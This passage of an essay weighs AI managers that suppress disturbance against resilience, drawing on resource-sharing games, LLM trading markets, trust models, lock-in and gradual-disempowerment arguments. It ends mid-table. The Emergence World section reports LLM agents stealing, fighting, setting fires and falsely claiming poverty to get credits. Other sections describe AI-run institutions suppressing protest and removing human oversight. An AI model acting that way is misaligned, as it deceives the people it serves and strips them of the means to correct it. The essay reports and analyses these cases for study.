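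Buying AI models from different companies may provide less variety than it seems to. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The study measured test answers, not failures in institutions. The best-known case of shared software failing in many places at once is the CrowdStrike security update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, but the cause was an ordinary bug rather than a shared error of judgement.

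Natural systems often have many overlapping controls. Holling describes 35 species of birds that eat insect larvae in the forests of eastern Canada and help determine when budworm outbreaks start. Some eat a moderate number of larvae whether larvae are scarce or plentiful, while others eat heavily only within a narrow range of larval densities. Their combined control is inefficient but hard to disrupt. Cities could copy this by using AI managers with different data, objectives and methods, but each city on its own would still do best to buy the model with the best record.

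### Protest and the need for people

Protests can correct the institutions they disrupt, so an AI manager that prevents protests may also prevent improvements. Beraja and colleagues found causal evidence from China that AI can prevent protests. They separated the effect of facial-recognition purchases from other differences between places by using the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but is unrelated to the purchases. Good protest weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

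Their study doesn't show that those places were governed worse as a result. That would be true only if protests led to improvements, which they sometimes do. In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in England rioted over wages and threshing machines. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect politicians who supported parliamentary reform, which followed in 1832. In the United States in the 1960s, the effect depended on the type of protest. Omar Wasow found in 2020 that peaceful protests led by Black activists increased white support for the Democrats, while violent ones reduced it. An AI manager that suppressed all protest would also prevent the peaceful protests that can build support.

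Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their people partly because of votes and protests, but perhaps more because they depend on their people's work and cooperation. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its orders. Officials and police officers can also refuse an order. Even autocrats have had to educate their populations to compete economically, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an important cause of later democracy in South Korea and Taiwan.

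AI could remove these needs one by one. A state could tax the profits of AI companies, replace its officials with software and shut down unrest before it put any pressure on the government. Competition would push each institution to replace people with something cheaper, so this could happen without a malicious AI or a sudden jump in ability. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that when AI systems work much faster than people, human deliberation starts to look like a delay, and institutions will rationally remove it. The argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but the incentive is easy to see. For example, a city that pays £2 million a year for caseworkers to review decisions will be tempted to stop if it finds that they change few of them.

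The main historical evidence is an analogy with rentier states, which live on income such as oil money and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that can ignore their people. Political scientists disagree about this. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. Institutions that people built while the state needed its citizens may therefore last after that need has gone, although no state has yet stopped needing people as completely as Kulveit and colleagues imagine.

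Their argument doesn't depend on a stability objective, since any cheap and capable AI could make people less necessary. The danger they describe also differs from brittleness. A brittle institution eventually collapses, which may lead to reform, as the wood shortage did in New Brunswick. Kulveit and colleagues fear an institution that serves people badly and does not collapse, because it no longer depends on anyone who could make it fail. In the invented city, a benefit office like this would run smoothly for decades while paying tenants too little to live on, because nothing would force it to change.

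## Experiments and models of groups managed by AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from forests, lakes, banks and hospitals. In a few recent experiments, an AI system managed real people, or AI agents formed societies and markets. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe how such systems recover from shocks.

### A learned manager for a shared pool

The closest thing to a direct test is an online game in which an AI manager divides a shared resource among four people (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*). The pool starts at 200 units. Each round, the manager gives every player some units, and each player decides how many to keep and returns the rest. Players earn money for the units they keep. Returned units grow by 40 per cent and go back into the pool, which can't hold more than 200 units and can't recover once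 it is empty.

If the manager hands out a full pool every round, the players must return about 71 per cent of it (1/1.4) to refill it. Together they can keep about 57 units a round for as long as the game lasts. But each player does better by returning less and leaving the others to make up the difference.

The researchers compared the AI manager with three fixed rules, all based on one formula for player $i$'s share:

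$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

$R$ is the size of the pool and $c_i$ is the amount player $i$ returned in the previous round. With $w = 1$ everyone gets an equal share, with $w = 0$ shares are proportional to what each player returned, and $w = 0.5$ mixes the two.

To train the manager, the team first built neural networks that imitated human players. The manager learned by trial and error with these simulated players, and its reward was the total amount they kept over the game. Forty groups of new human players then played 40 rounds under each policy.

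| Policy | Games in which at least one player was still active at the end | Games in which all four were |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% |
| AI manager | 65% | 55% |

Players kept about 150 per cent more under the AI manager than under proportional shares, the best of the fixed rules. They also ended up more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

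The manager varied its allocations with the size of the pool. It gave generous and fairly equal shares when the pool was full, and favoured the players who returned most when it was low. When the researchers fed it false readings of the pool in simulated games, its offers changed in the same way, so it was responding to the pool level it was shown. If a player returned nothing, it usually withheld units for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to draw the player back in. One such lapse excludes a player permanently under proportional shares, but has no consequence under equal shares until the pool runs out.

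A simple rule from Koster's team did about as well as the AI manager. The rule set $w = (R/200)^{22}$, so it divided all of a full pool equally, but only about a third of the pool at 190 units and a tenth at 180. A retrained manager later produced higher total earnings than this rule, but also more inequality, and players preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. Players did not learn to exploit the retrained manager. When groups played three games in a row, their earnings rose from game to game under that manager and fell under proportional shares.

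These results show that an AI manager need not favour stability. This one could observe the pool, which was the slow variable, and its reward covered the whole game, so it kept the pool going even though this meant uneven incomes and brief penalties. The city's benefit office lacks both features. But the experiment is weak evidence that enforced stability causes collapse. Equal shares failed because they rewarded people for returning little, no policy in the experiment had a stability objective, and no outside shock hit the pool. Penalties would also be much harsher in real life, where an excluded tenant could lose a home rather than part of a small bonus.

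### Simulated societies

Researchers can run simulated towns of agents built on language models for weeks and test whether orderly societies are also the ones that last. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five such towns, each with ten agents, which the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days. The agents could talk, vote, work, steal, fight and set fire to buildings, though the rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. An agent that ran out of energy died. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

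The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The last column counts cases in which an agent asked others for credits, the town's currency, and claimed to have none when its account showed that it had some.

| Model | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
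| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Towns with less crime did not consistently have higher survival. Of the two towns with almost no crime, one kept all its agents and the other lost all of them within a week because they failed to do what was needed to survive. The town with the most crime lost no agents. The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 45 crimes a day, but all the agents survived in one and none survived in the other.

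A falling crime rate could also have a bad cause. In the mixed town, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Someone who saw only the crime figures might have thought that the agents' behaviour had improved.

The Claude town most resembles the benefit office. It recorded no crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception of any town, which the crime count left out. Its agents also cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour of proposals, and Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping. This doesn't make the town brittle, and it lasted the full 15 days, but nobody knows how it would have coped with a serious shock. The platform can simulate shortages and infrastructure failures, but the reported comparison gave every town the same conditions and didn't test any of them this way.

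Emergence AI also claims that these societies reach tipping points instead of declining gradually. Five towns of ten agents each are weak evidence for this, especially because the designers built in a threshold by making agents die when they lack energy. The company ran each set-up several times and saw the same broad pattern, but it published figures from only one run of each and used cheaper models rather than the developers' best. No AI manager ran the towns, so they show how agents govern themselves but provide little evidence of how an AI manager would govern people.

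The mixed town does show that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with each other, and in 0.4 per cent when they lived with other models. Claude agents committed no violations when they lived only with each other, and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. The company describes this as peaceful agents taking up intimidation and theft, which exaggerates the significance of three violations.

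### Calm traders and unstable markets

Financial markets raise the same problem, because traders who each act sensibly can still make a market unstable. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models follow the herd. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In it, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and traders act one at a time. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and gets a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time.

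Four language models acted on their own hints in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals did so in 46 to 51 per cent. The models traded one way regardless of their hints in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for people. In those cases, the models tended to trade against the crowd.

Following the crowd is sometimes the profitable choice. In one version of the experiment, the market maker, who sets the price, thinks there is only a 15 per cent chance that anything has happened to change the asset's value, while most traders know that something has. The market maker therefore raises the price cautiously, and with the experiment's numbers it reaches about 58 after two purchases. A third trader with a bad hint should still value the asset at about 69, because the two earlier purchases probably reflect good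 hints. That trader should therefore buy despite the bad hint, and the purchase gives no one else any new information.

After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, the models herded more, though still not readily. A bank that uses AI to trade would probably give it similar instructions. Hansen and Lee warn that even profitable herding can speed up price swings and forced sales. The models also made very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad.

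The experiment also gives each trader a separate hint, which real traders using the same model might not have. The majority of 11 traders is right about 92 per cent of the time if each has an independent hint that is right 70 per cent of the time, but only 70 per cent of the time if one model gives them all the same hint. With a shared hint, the market will make large mistakes more often even if every trader follows its own information. Hansen and Lee leave this problem to other research and stress that they did not try to model a real market.

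Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, did simulate whole markets. Six language-model traders forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts. The price depends on the average forecast:

$$p_t = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05}$$

The asset's underlying value is 60. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100. High forecasts therefore nearly come true, and only a weak pull brings the price back towards 60. Human traders in the original version of this experiment usually produced bubbles.

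Fifteen models were each tested in a market containing only copies of that model. Three settled at or very near 60, seven were less accurate but produced no bubbles, and five produced bubbles in some or all runs. A market that combined six different models had bubbles in 26 of its 50 runs, although only two of the six had produced bubbles on their own. Twenty-one runs of this mixed market were fairly calm in the first half. Of these, 15 stayed calm and 6 later had a bubble, even though nothing outside the market had changed.

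The calm models contributed to the price rise because they adapted. The price went much above 650, which could not have happened if the two calmest models had kept forecasting 60. Another experiment put one calm model among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that reliably produces bubbles. Both calm models tested this way first forecast 60 and then started following the trend.

| Calm model | Its average earnings per period | Average earnings of the five Qwen traders | Effect on price swings |
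|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | Larger |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | Smaller |

The model that steadied the market earned less than the traders around it, while the model that worsened the market's swings earned more than those around it. If companies choose trading software by its profits, they will tend to choose the kind that worsens swings. A regulator that tested each model only in a market with others of its kind would have approved both.

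*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) did not find this instability. Language models kept prices near the underlying value in both single-model and mixed markets. The study used a different kind of market and older models, either of which could explain the difference. The models also varied less in strategy than human traders, so they probably had less response diversity.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) proposes that regulators stabilize AI-driven markets through the instructions given to traders' models, which would amount to giving every trader a stability objective. This might well prevent ordinary bubbles, but if the same instruction made all the models hold back from buying after a crash, there would be no buyers left to stop prices from falling further.

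These experiments show that neither a trader's calm behaviour on its own nor a calm first half is good evidence that a market is safe. They do not show that calm makes a market fragile. The late bubbles formed without a manager or a long build-up of debt.

### Heavy governance and slow recovery

Unlike the experiments, the two mathematical models deal directly with recovery from shocks. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, models a society in which people and AI systems depend on each other and institutions keep the AI in check. Its general equation is

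$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b - Ax - \nu x^3$$

where $x$ lists the state of the society, including its resources, trust, legitimacy and level of AI development. Outside support is $b$. The matrix $A$ adds up governance and other restraints and subtracts the benefits that people and AI bring each other, and the cubic term prevents runaway growth. The equation assumes that society always moves in whatever direction most improves a score for safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI's freedom to develop, less a penalty for conflict.

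Chakraborty proves that if the restraints outweigh the mutual benefits, the society has a single resting state and returns to it from any starting point. More governance makes this condition easier to meet. In a version with one variable and no cubic term, the resting state is $b/A$ and the rate of recovery is $A$. Doubling $A$ therefore halves the resting level, which is a drawback of heavy governance, but it also doubles the speed of recovery.

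The slow recovery appears in a separate simulation that tracks human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. The coexistence index in the table is high when the first three are high and conflict is low.

| Setting | Coexistence index | Conflict | Recovery from shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline governance | 0.991 | 0.060 | 4.0 to 7.4 time units |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.374 | Quick, but back to a state of high conflict |
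| Heavy governance | 0.352 | 0.207 | Quick after shocks to trust or physical conditions, 85.0 time units after a shock to governance |

Under heavy governance, the society copes well with everything except damage to governance itself. A benefit office that can no longer run without its AI manager has a similar weakness. The row for no governance also shows that a society can recover quickly but return to a bad state.

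It is hard to tell which assumption produces the figure of 85, because Chakraborty describes the simulation's links in words and promises to release the code later. A high penalty on AI development eventually leads to the heavy-governance result, probably because the penalty limits the benefits that would otherwise help the society rebuild its institutions. The proofs don't resolve the question, because their condition for a single resting state can't hold in the simulation. From different starting points, the simulated society ended in good coexistence 52.5 per cent of the time, in domination by AI 40.5 per cent and in a poor state with few benefits 7 per cent.

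The simulation's numbers do not come from any real society, and a recovery that takes 85 time units is slow but is not a collapse. Governance in this model also means people restraining AI, while the brittleness argument is about AI restraining people. The simulation gives a possible example of over-control, but it doesn't show how likely over-control is.

### High trust close to instability

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model public trust in AI-run services and the controversies that damage it. In the full model, people in a network influence one another's trust. For a single typical person, it reduces to

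$$T_{t+1} = aT_t + (1-a)T_0 - bS_t$$

$$S_{t+1} = \mu + M_{t+1}, \qquad M_{t+1} = \gamma M_t + \alpha T_t + \beta S_t$$

Trust, $T$, runs from 0 to 2. Each period, it keeps part of its previous value, drifts back towards the person's natural level, $T_0$, and falls when there is controversy, $S$. Controversy has a constant source, $\mu$, and a memory, $M$. A share $\gamma$ of the memory lasts from one period to the next, and $\beta$ measures how strongly one controversy feeds the next. The model also assumes that trust adds to controversy, through $\alpha$, because people pay more attention when a trusted service fails.

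Whether a shock fades depends on the solutions $\lambda$ of

$$(a-\lambda)(\gamma+\beta-\lambda) + \alpha b = 0$$

The system recovers if all of them are smaller than 1 in size. When $\alpha b$ is small, this roughly means $\gamma + \beta$ must be below 1. The person's natural level of trust does not appear in the equation.

Suppose one city's AI-run benefit office is widely trusted ($T_0 = 1.9$) and another's is not ($T_0 = 0.8$), but controversies are more self-reinforcing in the first. The results below use $a = 0.65$, $b = 0.03$, $\alpha = 0.005$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, all within the ranges that Lai and colleagues used.

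| Office | $\beta$ | Usual trust | Usual controversy | Time for nine-tenths of a shock to fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.48 | 1.65 | 2.9 | 111 periods |
| Distrusted | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 22 periods |

The trusted office takes five times as long to recover. If $\beta$ rose to 0.52, for instance because social media began to spread each scandal further, even a small scandal there would keep growing. A city that tracked only trust would miss this danger. Tracking controversy as well would give it some warning, because controversy is much higher in the trusted office.

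The result follows mostly from the model being linear. In any linear model with fixed parameters, a variable's usual level and its speed of recovery are separate, so this model was bound to allow high trust close to instability. Lai and colleagues present this as a possibility, not a finding about real governments, because they have not fitted the model to data. They also point out that trust can recover quickly because people have given up on complaints that nobody dealt with.

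Because the model is linear, it also cannot represent the kind of collapse that the brittleness argument is about. A stable system recovers from a shock of any size, and only a change in the parameters can make it unstable. To represent a collapse like that of Holling's grassland, the model would need a threshold, for example a level of distrust at which people permanently stop using the service.

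### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares an AI manager that aims for stability with one that tolerates disturbance on the same social system, over a long period with rare, large shocks. The wildfire study compared rewards over a simulated century, but for managing a forest. The surprise-minimising agents had a stability objective but did not manage a society. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the sharing game to networks of overlapping local pools, but it still compares equal, proportional and learned allocation rather than these two objectives.

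Koster's game could be adapted to fill part of this gap. Researchers could train a second manager to keep each player's allocation steady, and occasionally destroy half the pool without warning. The game would have to be much longer, because if such a shock came once in 200 rounds on average, only about 18 per cent of 40-round games would include one, and in the rest the steady manager might look better. The imitation players could play thousands of rounds, but they learned from people who had never seen the pool suddenly halve, so their behaviour after a shock would be a guess at how people would react.

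## When suppressing disturbance is right, and who pays when it is allowed

No experiment has yet compared an AI manager that aims for stability with one that tolerates disturbance, so a city choosing between them must rely on other evidence. Much of that evidence favours stability. Several of the most successful public policies of the past century work by suppressing disturbance, and many people say they would pay a lot to live with less of it.

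### What instability costs

A forest can recover from a fire and may be healthier afterwards, but some human losses are permanent. A family that loses its home in a housing crisis does not get it back when the city later builds a better benefit office as a result. The brittleness argument is about whether the system survives, and a system's survival can depend on harm to its parts. Holling's spruce-fir forest lasted for centuries because the budworm kept killing its fir trees.

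People also need to know roughly what is coming. Suppose a tenant has savings of £300 and can cut other spending by £50 a month. The tenant can cover a shortfall of £50 a month for a year, which adds up to £600. If the same £600 shortfall came in one month, £250 of rent would go unpaid. Swings in income are common among poorer households. Jonathan Morduch and Rachel Schneider tracked the finances of 235 American households for a year and found that income was at least 25 per cent above or below its average in about five months out of twelve.

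Rules also need some stability. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways in which a lawmaker can fail to make law at all, and one is to change the rules so often that people can't plan around them. An AI manager that changed benefit rules every week would fail in this way, whether it did so to create disturbance or to keep spending flat.

All this supports steady incomes and steady rules. The manager of the invented city is instead rewarded for steady spending, which it achieves by making tenants wait for their money.

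Countries with more volatile economies seem to grow more slowly. *Cross-Country Evidence on the Link Between Volatility and Growth* (Ramey and Ramey, 1995) compared 92 countries between 1962 and 1985. Average growth was about 0.15 percentage points lower for each extra percentage point in the standard deviation of annual growth, or 0.21 points lower after controlling for investment, education, population growth and initial income. A country one standard deviation more volatile than another grew over half a point a year more slowly, which would leave it about 12 per cent poorer after 25 years. Among 24 richer countries, a negative link appeared only after controlling for initial income.

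Iraq had the most volatile growth in the larger group and Sweden the least, but they also differ in many other ways. Ramey and Ramey partly dealt with this by looking at volatility linked to government spending and controlling for anything fixed about each country or common to each year, and the link between volatility and growth remained. But *Are Average Growth Rate and Volatility Related?*, a replication from the Bank of Canada, found that the original result depends on the choice of countries and on how researchers measure growth. For example, if output rises from 100 to 120 and falls back to 100, average growth is zero in logarithms, which Ramey and Ramey used, but 1.7 per cent in ordinary percentages.

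One plausible explanation for the link is that firms put off investments they can't reverse. Ramey and Ramey found no sign of this in total investment. *Volatility and the Investment Response* (1996) separated private from public investment in developing countries and found that private investment was lower where volatility was higher. Public investment was sometimes higher there, which hid the effect in the total.

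Economists disagree far more about what ordinary booms and recessions cost. Lucas (2003), in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, imagined a consumer whose spending no longer varied around its trend, and asked what share of it the consumer would give up in return. The answer is roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma\,\sigma^2$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much the consumer dislikes risk and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of spending around its trend. With $\gamma = 1$ and a standard deviation of 3.2 per cent, the cost is 0.05 per cent. Other methods give answers a hundred or more times larger.

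| Method | Share of spending people would give up to end the cycle | For a household that spends £30,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas's formula | 0.05% | £15 |
| Asking people in a survey | 5 to 6% | £1,500 to £1,800 |
| Simulating recessions as disasters of varying size | About 15% | £4,500 |

The survey figure comes from *What would you pay to eliminate business cycles or inflation* (2025), which also reports that people in countries with a more volatile history would pay more. Respondents did not actually have to pay, so their answers may be too high. The last figure comes from *Disasters Everywhere* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2024). Its simulated households suffer falls in consumption that good years need not offset, whereas Lucas's consumer makes up in booms for what is lost in recessions. *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth* adds that if fluctuations slow growth,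 their cost could be substantial even by Lucas's reasoning.

Lucas's formula also assumes that everyone shares each recession equally, which Lucas acknowledged is untrue. If average spending falls by 1.5 per cent because one person in 20 loses 30 per cent, the average squared loss is 20 times what it would be if everyone lost 1.5 per cent. The true cost is therefore probably well above £15 a household, though I would not rely on any of the larger figures.

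Lucas also thought that economists had solved the problem of preventing depressions "for all practical purposes". The worst financial crisis since the 1930s came five years later. If crises account for much of the cost of instability, preventing small recessions in a way that makes a crisis worse could do much more harm than good. But Jordà and colleagues also found substantial costs from the smaller, more frequent recessions, so tolerating those does harm too.

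### Aviation, vaccination and deposit insurance

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Wear does build up in an aircraft, but mechanics inspect and replace parts on a schedule instead of waiting for a minor breakdown. Small failures still get attention through a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, in which American pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional ones.

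The system works only if the reports are good. In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew disabled the automatic trim and landed safely, but their written report left out much of what had happened. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Risk-taking has risen in aviation too, but regulators decide by how much. Once altimeters were accurate enough, regulators cut the vertical gap between aircraft at high altitude from 2,000 feet to 1,000. This made room for more flights but used up some of the safety margin that better altimeters had provided.

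Vaccination deals with a stock that really does behave like fuel, namely people with no immunity. Suppose each measles case would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. An outbreak can then grow only when more than one person in 15, or 6.7 per cent, is susceptible. If people live for 75 years on average and there is little measles about, the susceptible share $s$ changes roughly as

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{1}{75}\,(1 - v - s)$$

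where $v$ is the share of newborns that vaccination protects. Start with 5 per cent susceptible, just after an epidemic.

| Policy | Where the susceptible share is heading | Time until a large outbreak is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate patients, no vaccine | 100% | 16 months |
| Protect 85% of newborns | 15% | 14 years |
| Protect 95% of newborns | 5% | Never |

Isolation alone stops measles from spreading but lets the number of susceptible people grow, much as fire suppression lets fuel build up. Vaccination gives people the immunity that was measles' one benefit, without the illness. At 95 per cent coverage, the number of susceptible people levels off below the point at which an outbreak can spread. The middle row shows the dangerous case, because 14 years without an outbreak would look like success.

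Long periods without outbreaks can also make parents careless about vaccines. The share of American children starting kindergarten with both measles doses fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25, and in 2025 the United States had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most since 1992. Distrust of vaccines also played a part. Health agencies investigate individual cases, so small failures are at least visible.

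The United States began vaccinating children against chickenpox in 1995. Britain held back, partly because contact with infected children may boost adults' immunity to shingles, which the same virus causes. This was a reasonable argument for tolerating the disease, but American data later did not show the feared surge in shingles. Britain's vaccine advisers recommended the vaccine in 2023, and routine vaccination began in January 2026. In the meantime, children kept catching chickenpox, and a few became seriously ill, for a benefit to adults that turned out to be small or absent.

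Deposit insurance has a more mixed record. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933. Federal insurance began in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. The insurance suppresses runs, in which frightened depositors all withdraw their money at once, but it need not prevent bank failures. The insurer can close a bad bank, repay its depositors and investigate what went wrong.

The weakness of deposit insurance is that it encourages risk-taking, because insured depositors have little reason to care what a bank does with their money. In the 1980s, many American savings and loan associations, which mainly lent for housing, were insolvent. Regulators let them stay open, and some used insured deposits to make risky investments in the hope of recovering. More than 1,000 closed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion. Using data from 61 countries, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt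 and Enrica Detragiache found in 2002 that explicit deposit insurance was associated with more banking crises, especially in countries with weak institutions. Deniz Anginer and colleagues later found that it was associated with riskier banks before the 2008 crisis but safer banks during it.

Using an AI manager to end late rent payments would be more like deposit insurance than vaccination, because landlords could respond by borrowing more. The city would need someone to monitor those debts, as bank supervisors are supposed to monitor banks.

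### What warm-blooded animals concede

Warm-blooded animals, Holling's own counterexample, thrive under tight temperature control despite having a smaller margin for error in body temperature. Holling concluded that reducing variability "inevitably" reduces resilience in the part being regulated, but three groups of animals are too little evidence for that. The ancestors of warm-blooded animals may have had a narrow survivable range first and evolved tight control because they needed it.

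The animal as a whole does well partly because its controls overlap. When humid air makes sweating less effective, the body can still send more blood to the skin. Variability also shifts from body temperature to behavior, since a mammal whose muscles stay warm can hunt on a cold night and explore new places. Because the animal lives so close to its lethal temperature, errors show up at once. Holling compared this with high-performance aircraft, which engineers design to fly near the edge of instability.

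The energy this control uses makes an animal more vulnerable to food shortages. A shrew can starve within hours, while a crocodile can go months without food. These arrangements also evolved across an enormous number of animals, as those that regulated badly died, whereas a city has only one benefit office to experiment on.

The example shows that tight control of something vital can last, but the warnings about relying on a single control and about the narrow margin of whatever is being controlled still apply. It also suggests that the invented city has chosen the wrong thing to hold steady. If tenants' ability to pay their rent is like body temperature, public spending is like metabolism, which has to speed up and slow down to keep the temperature constant. The AI manager instead holds spending steady and lets tenants' ability to pay drift.

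### Institutions that might never collapse

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

Past regimes ended because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology changed people's values or insiders rebelled. An institution run by AGI could avoid each of these. It could store its founders' goals in many places and use error correction to keep the copies intact. If its working AI systems drifted from those goals, it could restart an original copy of the AI and consult it. If it also began with uncontested military and economic power, it could build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone who might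 threaten it.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that goals can be stored and threats fended off, but less confident that AI systems can be kept loyal. Nobody has solved that problem, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out every source of drift. One remedy they propose is to have many systems decide by majority vote. If five systems each go wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time, but if they all share the same fault, it is still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

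If they are right, the brittleness argument fails for an institution this powerful, since it would collapse only under a shock that the manager couldn't suppress. The worry then is a bad institution that never collapses, which also concerns Kulveit and colleagues. Finnveden and colleagues share this worry and count locking in bad values as a possible existential catastrophe. But they also think some stability may be needed to protect basic rights or to stop anyone else from locking in something worse. They suggest an institution that resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

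The approved sources of change may contain the errors of their time. In 1780 fewer than 3 per cent of people in England and Wales could vote. An institution built then to resist every source of change except voting would have left change to those few voters. It would have tried to prevent the riots of 1830, which helped advance reform.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a different case for strong control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. If ten million people could each destroy a city, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63 per cent. Tolerating small disturbances would not help, because even a single attack would destroy a city. Bostrom concluded that such a world would need extremely effective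 policing and global governance, perhaps with constant surveillance, but warned that those powers could lead to tyranny.

Bostrom did not claim that the world is already like this. If it ever became so, the case for suppressing the weapon in question would be overwhelming, but that would be no reason to suppress strikes, bankruptcies or rent disputes. Control is much less likely to make present errors permanent if it covers one kind of act and leaves the rest of politics alone.

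### What is a society supposed to preserve?

Many social scientists object to applying ecological resilience to societies at all. *Is resilience a normative concept?* (Thorén and Olsson, 2017) defines resilience as a system's ability to absorb a disturbance while keeping some property. For a rubber ball under pressure, that property might be an unbroken surface. For a town, it is much harder to identify. If severe storms drive a community to move elsewhere, the same move counts as collapse if its location was essential and as adaptation if it wasn't.

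The benefit office has this problem too. Suppose landlords leave and thousands of tenants move to a cheaper city, but the office survives with its budget intact. It was resilient if $I$ is the office, but not if $I$ is the ability of poor people to live in the original city. An AI manager will preserve whatever its designers put in the score, and calling the result "resilience" can make a political choice look like a technical one.

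*Modeling social resilience* (Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues, 2023) adds the practical objection that it is hard to tell recovery from change in social organisations, because they change all the time and have no defined reference state. The paper's models cover groups of around a hundred people, such as teams of software developers, and leave out whole societies as too complex to model formally. The paper also notes that researchers lack agreed measures of how well an organisation can adapt, and that the usual early-warning signals can't be used without them.

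These objections are strong against any claim that an AI manager has found a society's safe operating space, but weaker against narrower claims. Thorén and Olsson accept that resilience is descriptive once someone has specified $S$, $D$ and $I$. A benefit office has legal duties, and a city can debate, adopt and measure a property such as "every eligible tenant can pay the rent on time".

Another complaint is that calling poor communities resilient flatters them but leaves them exposed, because a government can then decide they need no help. *Resilience Science Must-Knows*, by some of the field's leading researchers (Norström, Queiroz and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that some institutions cite a community's strength as a reason not to invest in it, and calls this reasoning flawed. It also acknowledges that resilience can be harmful, as when fossil-fuel economies resist change, and that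 crises don't reliably push societies in any one direction. A century ago, war, influenza and depression led to welfare states in some countries and fascism in others.

Critics have also accused resilience researchers of ignoring power and conflict. Thomas Hahn and Björn Nykvist tested this on 183 papers, as the Stockholm Resilience Centre reports in *Who's got the power?* (2017). A third of the papers treated adaptation as something people plan and organise, so the accusation is not true of the whole field. But in a set of 798 papers, fewer than 6 per cent mentioned power in the title, abstract or keywords. That measure is crude, and Hahn works at the centre, whose field the critics were attacking, but the figure does little to refute them.

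### Who bears the disturbance

The people who decide to allow a disturbance are often not the people it harms. In May 2011, the Mississippi threatened to flood Cairo, Illinois, a town of about 2,800 people. To lower the river, the US Army Corps of Engineers blew up a levee on the Missouri side and flooded about 130,000 acres of farmland. The government had bought the right to do this from landowners decades earlier. The Corps may well have been right to sacrifice farmland to save a town, but the water also destroyed Pinhook, a small, mostly Black village whose residents spent years seeking help to rebuild.

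Suppression has the same problem, but it is easier to miss. Suppose rents rise by £60 a month for 4,000 of the invented city's tenants, a total of £2.88 million over the first year. Somebody has to pay this whatever the AI manager does.

| Policy | The city pays | Tenants go short by |
|---|---|---|
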